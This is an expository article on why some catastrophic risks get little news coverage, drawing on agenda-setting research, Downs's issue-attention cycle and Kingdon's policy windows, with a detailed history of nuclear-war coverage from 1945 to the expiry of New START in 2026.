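# Why some catastrophic risks get little media attention

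## How issues enter the news and leave it

News organisations cover some dangers for years and barely mention others, and the amount of coverage often has little to do with the size of the danger. Since the 1960s, communication researchers and political scientists have studied how issues get into the news, mostly by looking at domestic problems such as crime, inflation and pollution. Their methods also apply to catastrophic risks, which could kill a very large number of people or do civilisation lasting damage. These risks include nuclear war, pandemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons. Three others involve artificial intelligence (AI). Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. AI misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to do harm, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons. In an AI takeover, AI systems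 would escape human control and gain lasting power over humanity, possibly causing extinction.

The mismatch between danger and coverage is easiest to see with ordinary causes of death, because governments count them. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared the twelve leading causes of death in the United States in 2023, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, by their share of deaths and their share of articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. Heart disease caused 29% of these deaths but received 4.1% of the New York Times's coverage of these causes, according to the summary in the Catalan newspaper Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025). Terrorism caused less than 0.001% of the deaths and received 18% of that coverage. Homicide caused under 1% of the deaths and received 52% of the Fox News website's coverage of the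 same causes. Owen Shen, a student at the University of California, San Diego, found a similar pattern in 2018 using the Guardian and the New York Times. By Shen's count, which Nieman Lab (2019) reported, homicide's share of coverage was about 31 times its share of deaths, while heart disease's was about a tenth.

There are no death records for catastrophes such as an AI takeover or a full-scale nuclear war, so anyone who thinks the press neglects these risks has to compare coverage with an estimate, and people disagree about the estimates. This makes a mismatch between coverage and risk harder to establish than it is for heart disease. It also makes it more important to know what affects coverage in general.

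### What coverage does to the public's list of worries

Agenda-setting is the effect of the amount of news coverage an issue gets on how important the public and politicians think it is. Writers described this effect before researchers had evidence for it. In 1922 the American journalist Walter Lippmann compared the press to a searchlight that picks one episode after another out of the dark. In the 1960s the political scientist Bernard Cohen remarked that journalists often fail to tell people what to think but succeed very well in telling them what to think about.

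Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered voters to name the main issues of the day, choosing people who were still undecided because they expected campaign news to influence them most. Over the same weeks they carried out a content analysis, systematically coding and counting the subjects covered by the local newspapers, the New York Times, two news magazines and two television networks' evening news. Most of the voters' answers concerned foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare or civil rights. In 1972 McCombs and Shaw reported a correlation of 0.967 (1 would be a perfect match) between the emphasis each issue received in the news and the emphasis voters gave it.

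A worked case shows what such a number means. Suppose the press and the public each rank five issues, and the two lists agree except that the issues in third and fourth place have changed places. Spearman's rho, the usual measure of agreement between rankings, is

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1),

where n is the number of issues and d is the difference between an issue's two ranks. Three issues have a difference of 0 and two have a difference of 1, so Σd² is 2, and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Had the first and last issues changed places instead, Σd² would be 32 and rho would be −0.6.

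With only five issues, chance alone would produce a rho of at least 0.9 about one time in 24, because five of the 120 possible orderings (the identical order and the four swaps of neighbours) reach that value. The calculation also covers only the issues on the lists, which is an important limitation for neglected risks. A danger that neither editors nor voters mention does not lower the correlation, so the priorities of press and public can match almost perfectly while both ignore something serious.

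Many more studies followed the one at Chapel Hill. McCombs's later review, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, counted more than 300 and put most of the correlations at 0.5 or better, though they vary widely. In Pamplona, Spain, the correlation between residents' concerns and coverage in the dominant local daily was 0.90, while in a mayoral election in Machida City, near Tokyo, it was 0.39. In Buenos Aires in 1997, it rose from 0.43 in September to 0.80 as the October election approached. Heavy coverage does not guarantee the effect. McCombs calls the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal a spectacular failure of agenda-setting, because Americans saw constant coverage of the affair but did not judge how well the president governed by it.

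McCombs explains this variation by what he calls the need for orientation. People take their cues from the news when a subject seems relevant to them and they feel unsure about it. The match with newspaper coverage was 0.68 among voters with a high need for orientation and 0.29 among those with a low need. People seem likely to feel unsure about distant catastrophes, but many may see them as having little relevance to their own lives. If so, coverage would probably move opinion somewhat less than the Chapel Hill figure suggests.

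### Which way the influence runs

None of these correlations shows what causes what. Newspapers sell to readers, so editors may be following public concern instead of leading it. Editors and voters may also both be responding to the same event, such as a war. In either case, the two lists would match even if the press had no influence on the public.

If issues rise and fall, a study that measures press coverage and public concern only once can also mislead, because it may catch them at different points. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, blamed such studies for much of the confusion in the early research and ran experiments instead. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, came to a Yale office on several consecutive days to watch what they believed were recordings of the previous evening's network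 news. For one group of 13 people, the researchers had spliced in genuine older stories about weaknesses in American defences, totalling about eighteen minutes over four days. For another group of 15, they had kept defence out of the newscasts. The first group moved defence from sixth to second place among eight national problems, while the second group left its position unchanged.

In a follow-up experiment, pollution rose from fifth place to second among viewers of pollution stories, but extra stories about inflation had no effect. Viewers of the inflation stories already rated inflation 18.5 on a scale that ended at 20, so the rating had almost no room to rise. The groups were small, so the sizes of the shifts are unreliable. The direction of cause is much more certain because the experimenters randomly assigned the stories each viewer saw.

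Laboratory findings like those from Yale may not apply to the national press, and randomising real news had long seemed impossible. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, managed it after nearly five years of negotiation with news outlets. They recruited 48 outlets, mostly small, and 33 of these took part in the main experiments. In each run, a group of two to five outlets chose a specific subject within one of eleven broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate, jobs or abortion, and prepared articles on it. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar in other news, then randomly selected one for the outlets to publish the articles. In the other week the outlets carried on as usual. Because the week was selected at random, and not in response to readers' interest or outside events,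 a difference in public discussion between the two weeks could be attributed to the articles.

The researchers ran the experiment 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016, counting Twitter posts about the whole policy area, not just the subject of the articles. Posts rose by 19.4% on the first day, but the effect shrank to about zero by the sixth. Over the week there were 13,166 additional posts, or 62.7% of an average day's volume. The paper's abstract uses that percentage, which makes the effect sound larger than it was, since the increase was 10.4% of the entire week's volume. The number of different people posting also rose by 23.9% on the first day, so the extra posts did not come only from the same people posting more. The balance of opinion moved 2.3 percentage points in the direction the articles leaned. Responses were similar among Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and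 people in the four regions of the country.

This is the best evidence that coverage causes public discussion, but it has limits that matter for catastrophic risks. People can post about an issue without thinking it the most important problem facing the country, and posts are further still from a change in policy. None of the eleven areas was a risk of mass death. The design excluded breaking news and favoured quiet weeks, so the results don't show how much effect an article has when it competes with a war for attention. King and colleagues also looked, without randomising, at a New York Times story about fracking and drinking water that appeared when little else on the subject was in the news. Discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% in a day. A large outlet may therefore have far more effect than a handful of small ones, although a single uncontrolled case cannot show how much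 more.

The effects were also brief. *Tracing the Time Lag in Agenda-Setting* (Stone and McCombs, 1981) used data from Charlotte and Syracuse to estimate that a subject takes two to six months to become one of the public's top few concerns. A week of articles gets people talking, but a risk probably needs months of coverage to become one of those concerns, and coverage tends not to last that long.

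### Downs's cycle

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the American economist Anthony Downs, gives the best-known account of why public attention fades. Downs was writing about the sudden popularity of environmental causes, and thought that public alarm had changed much faster than the environment had. He proposed a five-stage issue-attention cycle, in which an issue quickly gains public attention and then loses it while still unsolved.

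In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts or interest groups, but not the public. Then one or more dramatic events bring on "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". Downs's example was the urban riots of 1965 to 1967; Simonpoli (2023) adds the murder of George Floyd and the photograph of a drowned child on a Turkish beach. People are alarmed but confident that the country can solve the problem quickly, partly because voters press politicians to say it can. In the third stage, people realise how much money a solution would take and what sacrifices it would require from large groups who benefit from things as they are. Car owners, for example, dislike smog but want to drive. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the subject because it feels threatening, and others get bored. By this time, another issue is usually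 entering its own period of alarm and has the advantage of being new. In the post-problem stage, the issue occasionally regains the public's interest, and the agencies and programmes founded during the alarm continue their work.

Downs expected only some problems to follow this pattern, and those tend to meet three conditions. First, most people do not suffer from the problem, or suffer much less than a minority that Downs put at usually under 15% of the population. Second, the arrangements that cause the suffering bring real benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not intrinsically exciting, or has stopped being exciting, as the problems of American cities did once riots were no longer on television every night.

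Catastrophic risks only partly fit these conditions. Before a catastrophe, nobody suffers from it, which is an extreme case of Downs's condition on suffering, but if it happened, the victims would include the majority. The benefits are often easy to identify, since states value nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and companies and their customers value AI. Whether the risks are exciting is harder to judge, because films about nuclear war and rogue machines draw large audiences, but a risk that has not materialised provides no footage for the nightly news. Downs also thought conditions were usually far worse in the pre-problem stage than by the time the public noticed, but the reverse could hold for a technology that grows more capable every year.

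Downs based the cycle on impressions and offered no counts. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for it in the structure of the American government, assuming that politicians who take an interest in a problem create, replace or abolish the bodies that deal with it. They coded 2,071 such changes between March 1933 and July 1982 and sorted them by policy area and decade. Nearly every area had a clear peak. For the environment, 67% of all changes fell in the 1970s; for defence, 61% fell in the 1940s.

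Activity fell after the peak but stayed above its starting level. In defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. Downs had predicted something similar, and this part of his theory is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a burst of alarm has lasting benefits. Peters and Hogwood then compared the peaks with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Public concern and organisational activity peaked in the same decade in seven of twelve areas, and activity peaked in the decade after public concern in four more. Social welfare was the only area where activity peaked first.

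The 66% figure calls for some caution. The last "decade" in the data runs from 1970 to the middle of 1982, which inflates the count of later activity. Housing also peaked in the 1940s, and its average activity afterwards was no higher than before. Decades are a coarse unit for a cycle that may take months in the press, and the study contains no measure of news coverage. It supports the modest claim that institutions tend to outlast the public concern that accompanied their creation. Peters and Hogwood also doubted that attention to wars and energy crises would follow Downs's stages as attention to social problems does, since the events themselves keep such subjects in public view.

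### Kingdon's policy window

Governments act on only some of the issues that people talk about. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, offered an explanation in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe its purpose as explaining decisions in situations open to more than one interpretation. Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, journalists, officials and campaigners argue over which conditions count as problems. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and find out which are workable. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and who holds office. Policy can change during a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide.

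Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that somebody has to prepare solutions before policymakers turn to a problem, because attention often shifts before anyone can work out the options from scratch. Suppose that a laboratory accident puts a dangerous pathogen on the front pages for three weeks. If biosafety specialists have already drafted a licensing scheme, and a new government is looking for an early success, ministers can adopt the scheme. If the specialists need a year to write one, the story will have left the front pages long before they finish. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows of opportunity close before anybody uses them.

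A new problem, a new definition of an old one, a change of government or a change in the national mood can open a policy window. According to the summary published by the Commons Library, a resource for campaigners, the window can close when a crisis passes, key people leave, people believe somebody has fixed the problem, or no single alternative is agreed on. News coverage acts mainly on the problem stream, by getting a danger recognised. It cannot by itself supply a proposal or a willing government, so under Kingdon's model we should expect heavy coverage to bring no change in policy fairly often. How often coverage does change policy is a separate, empirical question.

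### Seven explanations for silence

All this concerns what happens once an issue has attention. A particular risk could get little attention for at least seven reasons, each of which should leave different evidence.

A catastrophic risk may get little coverage because it lacks news values, the features that make editors more likely to run a story, such as novelty, conflict, victims or a famous person. A danger that has existed for decades and has killed nobody this year lacks most of these. Agreement among experts can reduce coverage further. *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who observed that journalists find it hard to build a compelling story around consensus and drift to fresher subjects unless new events bring them back. If this explanation is right, coverage should jump when an accident, a quarrel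 or a celebrity supplies a news value, even if the danger has not grown.

Indexing, a term from the political scientist Lance Bennett, is the tendency of journalists to limit debate to the range of views held by officials and other powerful sources. When officials agree with one another, or have ruled a question out, reporters see no controversy to report. In the United States, federal decisions in the late 1980s and early 1990s limited official debate about genetically modified crops to short-term effects on health and the environment, excluding long-term risks and social costs (Nisbet 2006). Opponents later had to hope that contamination of the food supply with StarLink, a modified corn, would reopen the debate. Where indexing occurs, coverage should follow splits among ministers, generals or legislators more closely than it follows warnings from scientists.

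Some risks also get little coverage because news organisations and the public can attend to only a limited number of issues at once, a limit the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk called the carrying capacity of public arenas. Politicians have the same difficulty, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists limited bandwidth, competing demands and urgent requests among the barriers that keep an issue off a government's agenda. Peters and Hogwood also pointed out that the economy and defence so dominate answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem that people may not mention smaller issues they care about. A fall in coverage of a risk when an unrelated story breaks would suggest that lack of room is the cause.

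Governments or companies may withhold the facts a reporter would need, for instance about weapons programmes, laboratory accidents or the behaviour of unreleased AI systems. This secrecy is distinct from indexing, although both involve officials. It would probably lead to long quiet periods, with bursts of coverage after leaks, declassified files and court cases.

Audience avoidance is one explanation for low coverage. Readers may turn away from subjects that frighten them or seem hopeless, and editors who watch their traffic figures then commission fewer stories about them. Downs described such readers in his stage of declining interest, as people who feel threatened by a problem and suppress the thought of it. This explanation is simple to check, because it fails wherever stories about a risk draw large audiences.

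Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people repeat a claim because it seems plausible, and the repetition makes it seem more plausible. This most directly explains surges in coverage. Outlets pick up each other's stories so regularly that King and colleagues built their experiment around the habit, and this repetition can continue without new evidence. The same process can indirectly explain silence, because a risk that gets no initial attention is not repeated enough to seem worth covering.

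The remaining possibility is that an editor looked into the claim and judged it weak. The evidence may have been thin, or the people making the claim may have stood to gain from coverage, in which case leaving it out was good journalism. Critics who already believe in a risk are tempted to skip this explanation, but it deserves to be tested before any that blame the press. If it is right, coverage should grow as the evidence improves, and editors who rejected the story should be able to give reasons.

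A lack of coverage alone is consistent with all seven explanations, and several may operate together. To tell them apart, researchers can compare a year when the press ignored a risk with a year when it covered that risk heavily, or compare two risks of similar size that received very different coverage.

### Measuring a coverage gap

Coverage share is the number of articles about a subject divided by all the articles in a stated set, and the choice of set can greatly change the result. Suppose a group of newspapers publishes 100,000 articles in a year, of which 10,000 mention AI and 300 mention AI takeover. Takeover then has 3% of AI coverage (300 ÷ 10,000) and 0.3% of all news (300 ÷ 100,000). If the total stays the same the next year while AI articles grow to 30,000 and takeover articles to 600, takeover's share of AI coverage falls to 2% while its share of all news doubles to 0.6%, so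 the same data can be used to report either a decline or a boom.

A coverage gap is the difference between the coverage a risk gets and the coverage it would get by a stated standard. Without a standard, "too little" has no definite meaning. The comparison of deaths with headlines uses each cause's share of deaths as its standard. Acisu (2025) writes in *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, a note on the project's methods, that the researchers never expected coverage to match deaths exactly and wanted readers to know how far news leans towards exceptional events. They did not propose the standard as a rule for running a newspaper. It would be an odd one, since heart disease would fill more than a quarter of the space that these causes get and most of what editors printed about it would be old.

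People usually judge how much coverage a catastrophic risk deserves by expert estimates of harm, but these can vary widely. If an event would kill a billion people, an expert who gives it a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 expects an average of 100,000 deaths a year, while one who says 1 in 1,000 expects a million. Proportionate coverage would be ten times greater under the second estimate. Other possible standards include how much citizens could do about a risk and how much governments have yet to decide about it, and a risk that looks neglected by one standard can look amply covered by another.

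Most large counts of news articles rely on keywords, which introduces errors. Suppose a search for "AI" and "takeover" finds 300 articles, of which 180 are about AI taking control from humans and 120 are about one company buying another. The search also misses 90 articles that describe the AI scenario in other words, such as "loss of control" or "rogue AI". The true figure is 270, so the total of 300 is close only by luck, since 40% of the articles found are irrelevant and a third of the relevant ones are missing. In a year with many corporate mergers, the count could show a large rise in coverage of AI takeover that had not happened.

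A keyword count also treats a passing mention in the twentieth paragraph the same as a front-page investigation, even though, in McCombs's account, readers learn how much an issue matters partly from placement and headline size. And it ignores the frame, the angle from which a report presents an issue, such as an arms race or a threat to jobs. A column ridiculing the idea of AI takeover and a column warning of it each add one to the total. Human readers can tell the two apart, so careful studies have coders check at least a sample of the articles. The coders need a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether an article is about a risk or only mentions one.

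## Nuclear war in the news, from the Cold War to Ukraine

The press has covered nuclear war since August 1945, and coverage has risen and fallen several times. Tracking a single risk over that period makes coverage gaps easier to judge, because it doesn't require deciding whether nuclear war deserves more space than a pandemic. It only requires judging whether the danger fell enough between, say, 1960 and 1970 to justify a fraction of the coverage.

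### Fallout and the test ban

In 1954 American hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific, causing illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the test site. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer (1984) dates a surge in American magazine articles about nuclear weapons to that year. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive by-product of the tests, was turning up in wheat and milk. The Saturday Evening Post ran a two-part feature called "Fallout: The Silent Killer". President Kennedy added to the alarm during the Berlin crisis of 1961 by urging civil defence on television, and his administration distributed 35 million copies of a booklet about it. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October 1962.

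Editors had many reasons to cover fallout from nuclear tests. It had identifiable victims, it got into readers' milk, each new test gave reporters another story, and famous scientists such as Linus Pauling were willing to warn about it. But this was a different danger from nuclear war. Fallout from tests harmed people slowly, in peacetime, and governments could stop it without giving up any warheads.

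In September 1963 the US Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. According to Boyer, the number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons then dropped steeply. In 1959, 64% of Americans had named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16%, and the subject soon disappeared from the list of problems people named. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. Later in the decade the columnist Stewart Alsop complained of "something like a conspiracy of silence".

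The weapons programmes did not slow down. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, and it developed missiles that could carry up to sixteen warheads, each with its own target.

Boyer attributes the loss of interest to more than neglect. The danger depends on how likely leaders are to use the weapons as well as on how many they have, and relations between Washington and Moscow improved after 1963. An editor who ran fewer stories in 1966 than in 1962 may have judged the danger correctly. The size of the drop in attention is harder to defend. In a 1969 Gallup poll that asked for the two or three most important problems facing the nation, 2% of people mentioned nuclear war, in the same year that the Senate only narrowly approved a new missile defense system.

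Boyer considers two popular explanations for the silence insufficient. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought that people used "psychic numbing" to protect themselves from an unbearable prospect. Others believed that the Pentagon and its contractors were steering public opinion. Both influences may be real, but both were present in 1959 and 1969, so neither can explain a change between those years. The same reasoning applies to any account of press neglect.

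Boyer prefers five reasons that did change. Treaties gave an impression of progress. Underground tests produced no mushroom clouds for television to show, and the danger came to seem unreal. Publicity for nuclear power gave the atom a friendlier image. Strategy was left to specialists, whose theory of deterrence held that the purpose of the weapons was to stop the other side from using theirs. And the Vietnam War became the main concern of the news and the peace movement.

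The Vietnam War probably helped to keep nuclear weapons out of the news, but coverage had started to decline earlier. In the 1969 poll 63% of people named the war, and in 1973 the Wall Street Journal remarked that even attentive readers would hardly have noticed a new round of arms talks among the news from Vietnam. But Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was already describing the public's change of mood in January 1964, a year before the major American escalation. Attention also did not return when the war ended in 1975. A year later Norman Cousins, a founder of the campaign against nuclear testing, was still remarking that hardly anyone talked about nuclear stockpiles.

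*Nuke Pop* (2016), an online history of nuclear war in popular culture, offers another explanation, that the Cuban crisis frightened most Americans into avoiding the subject. This is hard to reconcile with the large audiences for *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's comedy about a general who starts a nuclear war, which opened fifteen months after the crisis. The test ban treaty fits the dates best. It ended the fallout that had given the news many of its events, victims and pictures. Without them, nuclear war was an abstract subject that had to compete with other news for space.

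The steepness of the fall is uncertain because Boyer gives no yearly totals. *Nuke Pop* gives yearly figures for fiction about nuclear war, which ranged from 7 to 35 works a year from 1946 to 1979 and from 30 to 85 a year in the 1980s, with the peak in 1987. Novels and films take years to make, so these figures are a late and rough guide to the news, but they suggest that nuclear war returned as a subject on a larger scale than before.

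### The freeze, nuclear winter and The Day After

By 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, the Senate had put aside another arms treaty, and NATO was planning to station new American missiles in Western Europe. Campaigners in the United States called for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. *Freeze the Literature of the Nuclear Weapons Debate*, a review of the books that influenced the movement, estimates that one million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. A crowd that large was newsworthy whatever editors thought of the cause. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield also took up the freeze in Congress, so reporters could cover a dispute among politicians as well as the protests.

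Before the autumn of 1983, most accounts of nuclear war concentrated on blast, heat and radiation. That autumn the astronomer Carl Sagan, whom millions knew from the television series Cosmos, and four colleagues described another danger, which they called nuclear winter. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to push temperatures inland far below freezing, even in summer. Harvests would then fail in countries that no bomb had hit. Sagan presented the idea to the public on 30 October in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States, and a conference on the subject opened in Washington the next day. The paper with the calculations appeared in Science on 23 December, nearly eight weeks later.

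The 1983 prediction of nuclear winter made an old danger newsworthy without any new kind of bomb, because the prediction itself was new, a celebrity promoted it, it had a memorable name, and it described consequences for neutral countries. Most readers heard the claim before outside specialists could study the paper. In 1986 the atmospheric scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published calculations that showed much milder cooling, and researchers still disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to affect the climate.

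On 20 November, three weeks after the Parade article, the ABC television network broadcast The Day After, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it, more than four in ten Americans. ABC followed the film with a studio discussion in which Sagan explained nuclear winter. Henry Kissinger and Robert McNamara also took part.

Dozens of research teams studied the broadcast's effects, helped by the size of the audience and a date announced in advance. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed their results in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). People spent more time thinking about nuclear war after the broadcast, but the increase faded after several weeks. People who had not watched the film also reported the increase, which suggests that the publicity mattered more than the film. Other news may also have contributed.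 Three days after the broadcast, the first of the new American missiles reached West Germany and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva.

Viewers came away expecting less food, worse medical care and fewer survivors in a nuclear war, and they rated their own chances of survival lower. But none of the fourteen papers Fiske cites found an effect on people's preferences about nuclear policy. The samples ranged from single classrooms to the whole country, and the interviews took place minutes to months after the film. Estimates of how likely a nuclear war was also stayed the same. People rang a free telephone number and contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, mostly for information, but there was no flood of letters to Congress or the White House. Politicians had long expected such films to have more effect. In 1959, Boyer reports, Eisenhower's civil defence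 director told the cabinet that On the Beach, in which the last survivors of a nuclear war choose suicide, was "very harmful" to efforts to encourage preparedness.

The Day After may have left policy views unchanged because it recommended no policy and because 77% of Americans already supported a freeze by both superpowers, which left little room for support to grow. Inflation ratings in the Yale television experiment had a similar limit. But a 1970 study of the documentary Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945 also found greater anxiety and unchanged policy views, so the result was probably not specific to one film or year. It also fits Bernard Cohen's view that the press directs attention more than opinion.

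Media coverage of nuclear war swung widely between 1945 and 1985, but Fiske found that in surveys from those years, Americans' beliefs about it changed very little. The main exception was the share who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, which rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the early 1980s. In a Pittsburgh survey, people on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three. Yet most people said they seldom worried about it, and hardly any took political action. The few who did differed from the rest mainly in that they often thought about nuclear war and believed citizens could do something about it.

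### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, reported a false alarm because he did not trust the new system and a real American attack would presumably have involved far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors. Relations between the superpowers were already very bad, because less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

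No newspaper reported the alarm at the time because the Soviet government kept it secret. The public learned of it only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Parade published Sagan's article five weeks after the alarm, and three weeks later 100 million Americans watched a dramatization of a fictional nuclear war. By the usual tests of news, the real incident was the better story, because it was new, had a hero and an adversary, and had actually happened. Secrecy is enough to explain why the press missed it, without dullness, tired readers or lack of space.

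The case also shows a limit of counting articles. Any count for the autumn of 1983 would make nuclear war look like a well-covered risk, although readers did not know about the false alarm, which was arguably the most important fact about that risk. How close the alarm came to causing a war is uncertain, since Petrov's superiors had other sources of information and might have concluded without him that it was false. When journalists did take up the story, they usually told it as the tale of a man who had saved the world. They still lost track of him, and newspapers did not learn of his death in May 2017 until that September.

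### Editorials after the Cold War

Interest in nuclear weapons became episodic after the Cold War. According to *Media representations of nuclear threats during the Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Marinescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024), reporters turned mostly to Iran and North Korea while Congress paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons under the Nunn–Lugar programme.

In *Comparing Nuclear Threat Perceptions Among Policy Shapers and Opinion Makers*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Bergstrom (2015) counted 861 editorials on nuclear subjects in four large American newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal and the Los Angeles Times, between September 2001 and September 2013. That is about 18 per paper per year, or one every three weeks. The same newspapers gave climate change more than twice as much coverage. As a measure of expert concern, Bergstrom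 used 292 articles from the same years in five foreign policy journals and magazines, including Foreign Affairs and Survival.

More than a third of the pieces in both groups were about Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. Fewer than a tenth covered nuclear terrorism, although President Obama had hosted a summit on nuclear security in 2010. Few pieces in either group covered South Asia, even though nuclear specialists often call it the region where nuclear war is most likely. The specialists were therefore neglecting a danger they rated highly in their own journals, so newspapers' preference for dramatic stories can't fully explain the neglect.

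Editorial writers and experts differed more in how much attention they gave North Korea, which took up twice as large a share of editorials as of policy articles. In the year after its nuclear test of February 2013, the four newspapers ran thirteen editorials about its weapons, while the journals ran five articles. America's arsenal was the subject of 21% of policy articles but 8% of editorials. The spread of nuclear weapons in general was the subject of 14% of policy articles and no editorials.

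Despite the lower percentage, the newspapers published slightly more pieces on the American arsenal than the journals did, with about 69 editorials (8% of 861) compared with about 61 articles (21% of 292). The zero is partly a result of the coding, because Bergstrom filed pieces about the spread of weapons to a particular country under that country. Editorials also show what a newspaper's leadership thought worth an opinion, not how many news reports it ran. Even so, the pattern is easy to recognise. A North Korean test gives an editorial writer a more immediate reason to write than warheads that have sat in American silos for decades.

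### The return of nuclear fear in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and put its nuclear forces on high alert three days later. Marinescu and colleagues coded 190 articles about nuclear threats that two Romanian news agencies published during the first year of the war. Coverage peaked during fighting near the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant and when leaders talked openly about nuclear attack. Almost all the articles (97.6%) tied nuclear threats to a current event. Presidents made up 28.5% of the people cited, and experts in physics and atomic energy 3.5%. About 95% of the articles drew on foreign sources, such as Agence France-Presse and Reuters. Romanian news about nuclear risk thus depended largely on what a few leaders said and which of their statements the international agencies passed on.

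Those leaders had their own reasons for talking. *Our work has been featured in Ukraine*, from Peace Research Center Prague, summarises a working paper on nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO in the first three years of the war. The paper found that Russian officials mostly tried to make escalation seem more likely and relied less on explicit threats. Reporters who relay such statements inform their readers but also help Moscow reach them.

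In Italy, news coverage of the war in Ukraine and public fear of nuclear war fell together. Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (2024), in *Apocalypse now or later?*, collected headlines about the war from 22 Italian news outlets in three fifteen-day periods. At the end of each period they asked a panel of Italians, 397 at the start, how worried they were about a nuclear world war and how likely they thought it was. The number of headlines fell 86% in four months, from 921 in March to 355 in May and 127 in July. Words expressing fear were about twice as frequent in March as later. The panel's worry fell sharply by May and more slowly after that, while their estimates of the probability of nuclear war fell steadily and they followed the news less.

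This result is weaker than it first appears, partly because the researchers searched for "Ukraine" and "war", so a headline about refugees counted the same as one about nuclear weapons. Russian and Western officials also made fewer nuclear threats as the months passed, and newspapers and the public may both have been reacting to that. The panel was young, with an average age of 28. There were also only three measurements, and with so few, almost any two declining trends will look alike.

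Lauriola and colleagues also link perceived probability to the number of headlines, because both fell steadily, and worry to the fear expressed in the headlines, because both fell mainly between March and May. But the number of headlines fell steadily only in percentage terms, by 61% and then 64%. In absolute terms it fell by 566 and then by 228, which resembles the decline in worry. The study is good evidence that attention and fear declined together, but not that the amount of news determines perceived probability while its tone determines worry.

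Guo, Duan and Yang (2025), in *Valuing or devaluing nuclear weapons in the war journalism*, compared newspapers in three nuclear-armed countries. They analysed 2,868 articles about the war in Ukraine from February 2022 to January 2023, with 1,619 from the New York Times, 1,073 from the Guardian and 176 from China's Global Times. The New York Times significantly reduced its coverage of nuclear weapons as the war went on. All three newspapers wrote about nuclear weapons in a neutral tone and emphasised their value. The American and Chinese papers concentrated on the fighting, while the Guardian gave more attention to peaceful ways to end it, especially after the war reached a stalemate.

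*Peace and War Journalism in the Coverage of the Russian War* (2024) is the media scholar Axel Bruns's notes on a conference talk about what appears to be the same project. According to the notes, the tone may be neutral because all three countries have nuclear weapons, and the American newspaper was more alert than the others to the risk that events could get out of control. Because the project used only one newspaper from each country, it can't show how far the differences are national.

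In Italy and the New York Times, attention fell within months, although the war continued and Russia kept its arsenal. Attention could also return quickly. *Alignment, Fractures, and Alternating Leadership in the Global Media Coverage* (2025) covers 190,864 Facebook posts by 112 news outlets over three and a half years of the war. It lists nuclear risk among the shocks that led outlets on five continents to cover the same subject at once.

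### The end of New START

New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited the long-range nuclear weapons that each could deploy. When it expired on 5 February 2026, the world's two largest arsenals had no legal limits for the first time in more than half a century. Editors had known the date for five years, so the expiry tests how the press covers a foreseeable change in nuclear risk that doesn't involve an explosion.

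Broadcasters covered the expiry of the New START treaty prominently, but not for long. PBS News Hour opened its programme on 4 February with a report of just over three minutes. The next morning, NPR's *New START treaty between the U.S. and Russia expires Thursday* (Maynes and Inskeep, 2026) ran for three and a half minutes. By that evening, the treaty was one of five items in PBS News Hour's *News Wrap* (2026), which lasted under six minutes in total and also covered Vice President Vance cheering on American athletes at the Winter Olympics.

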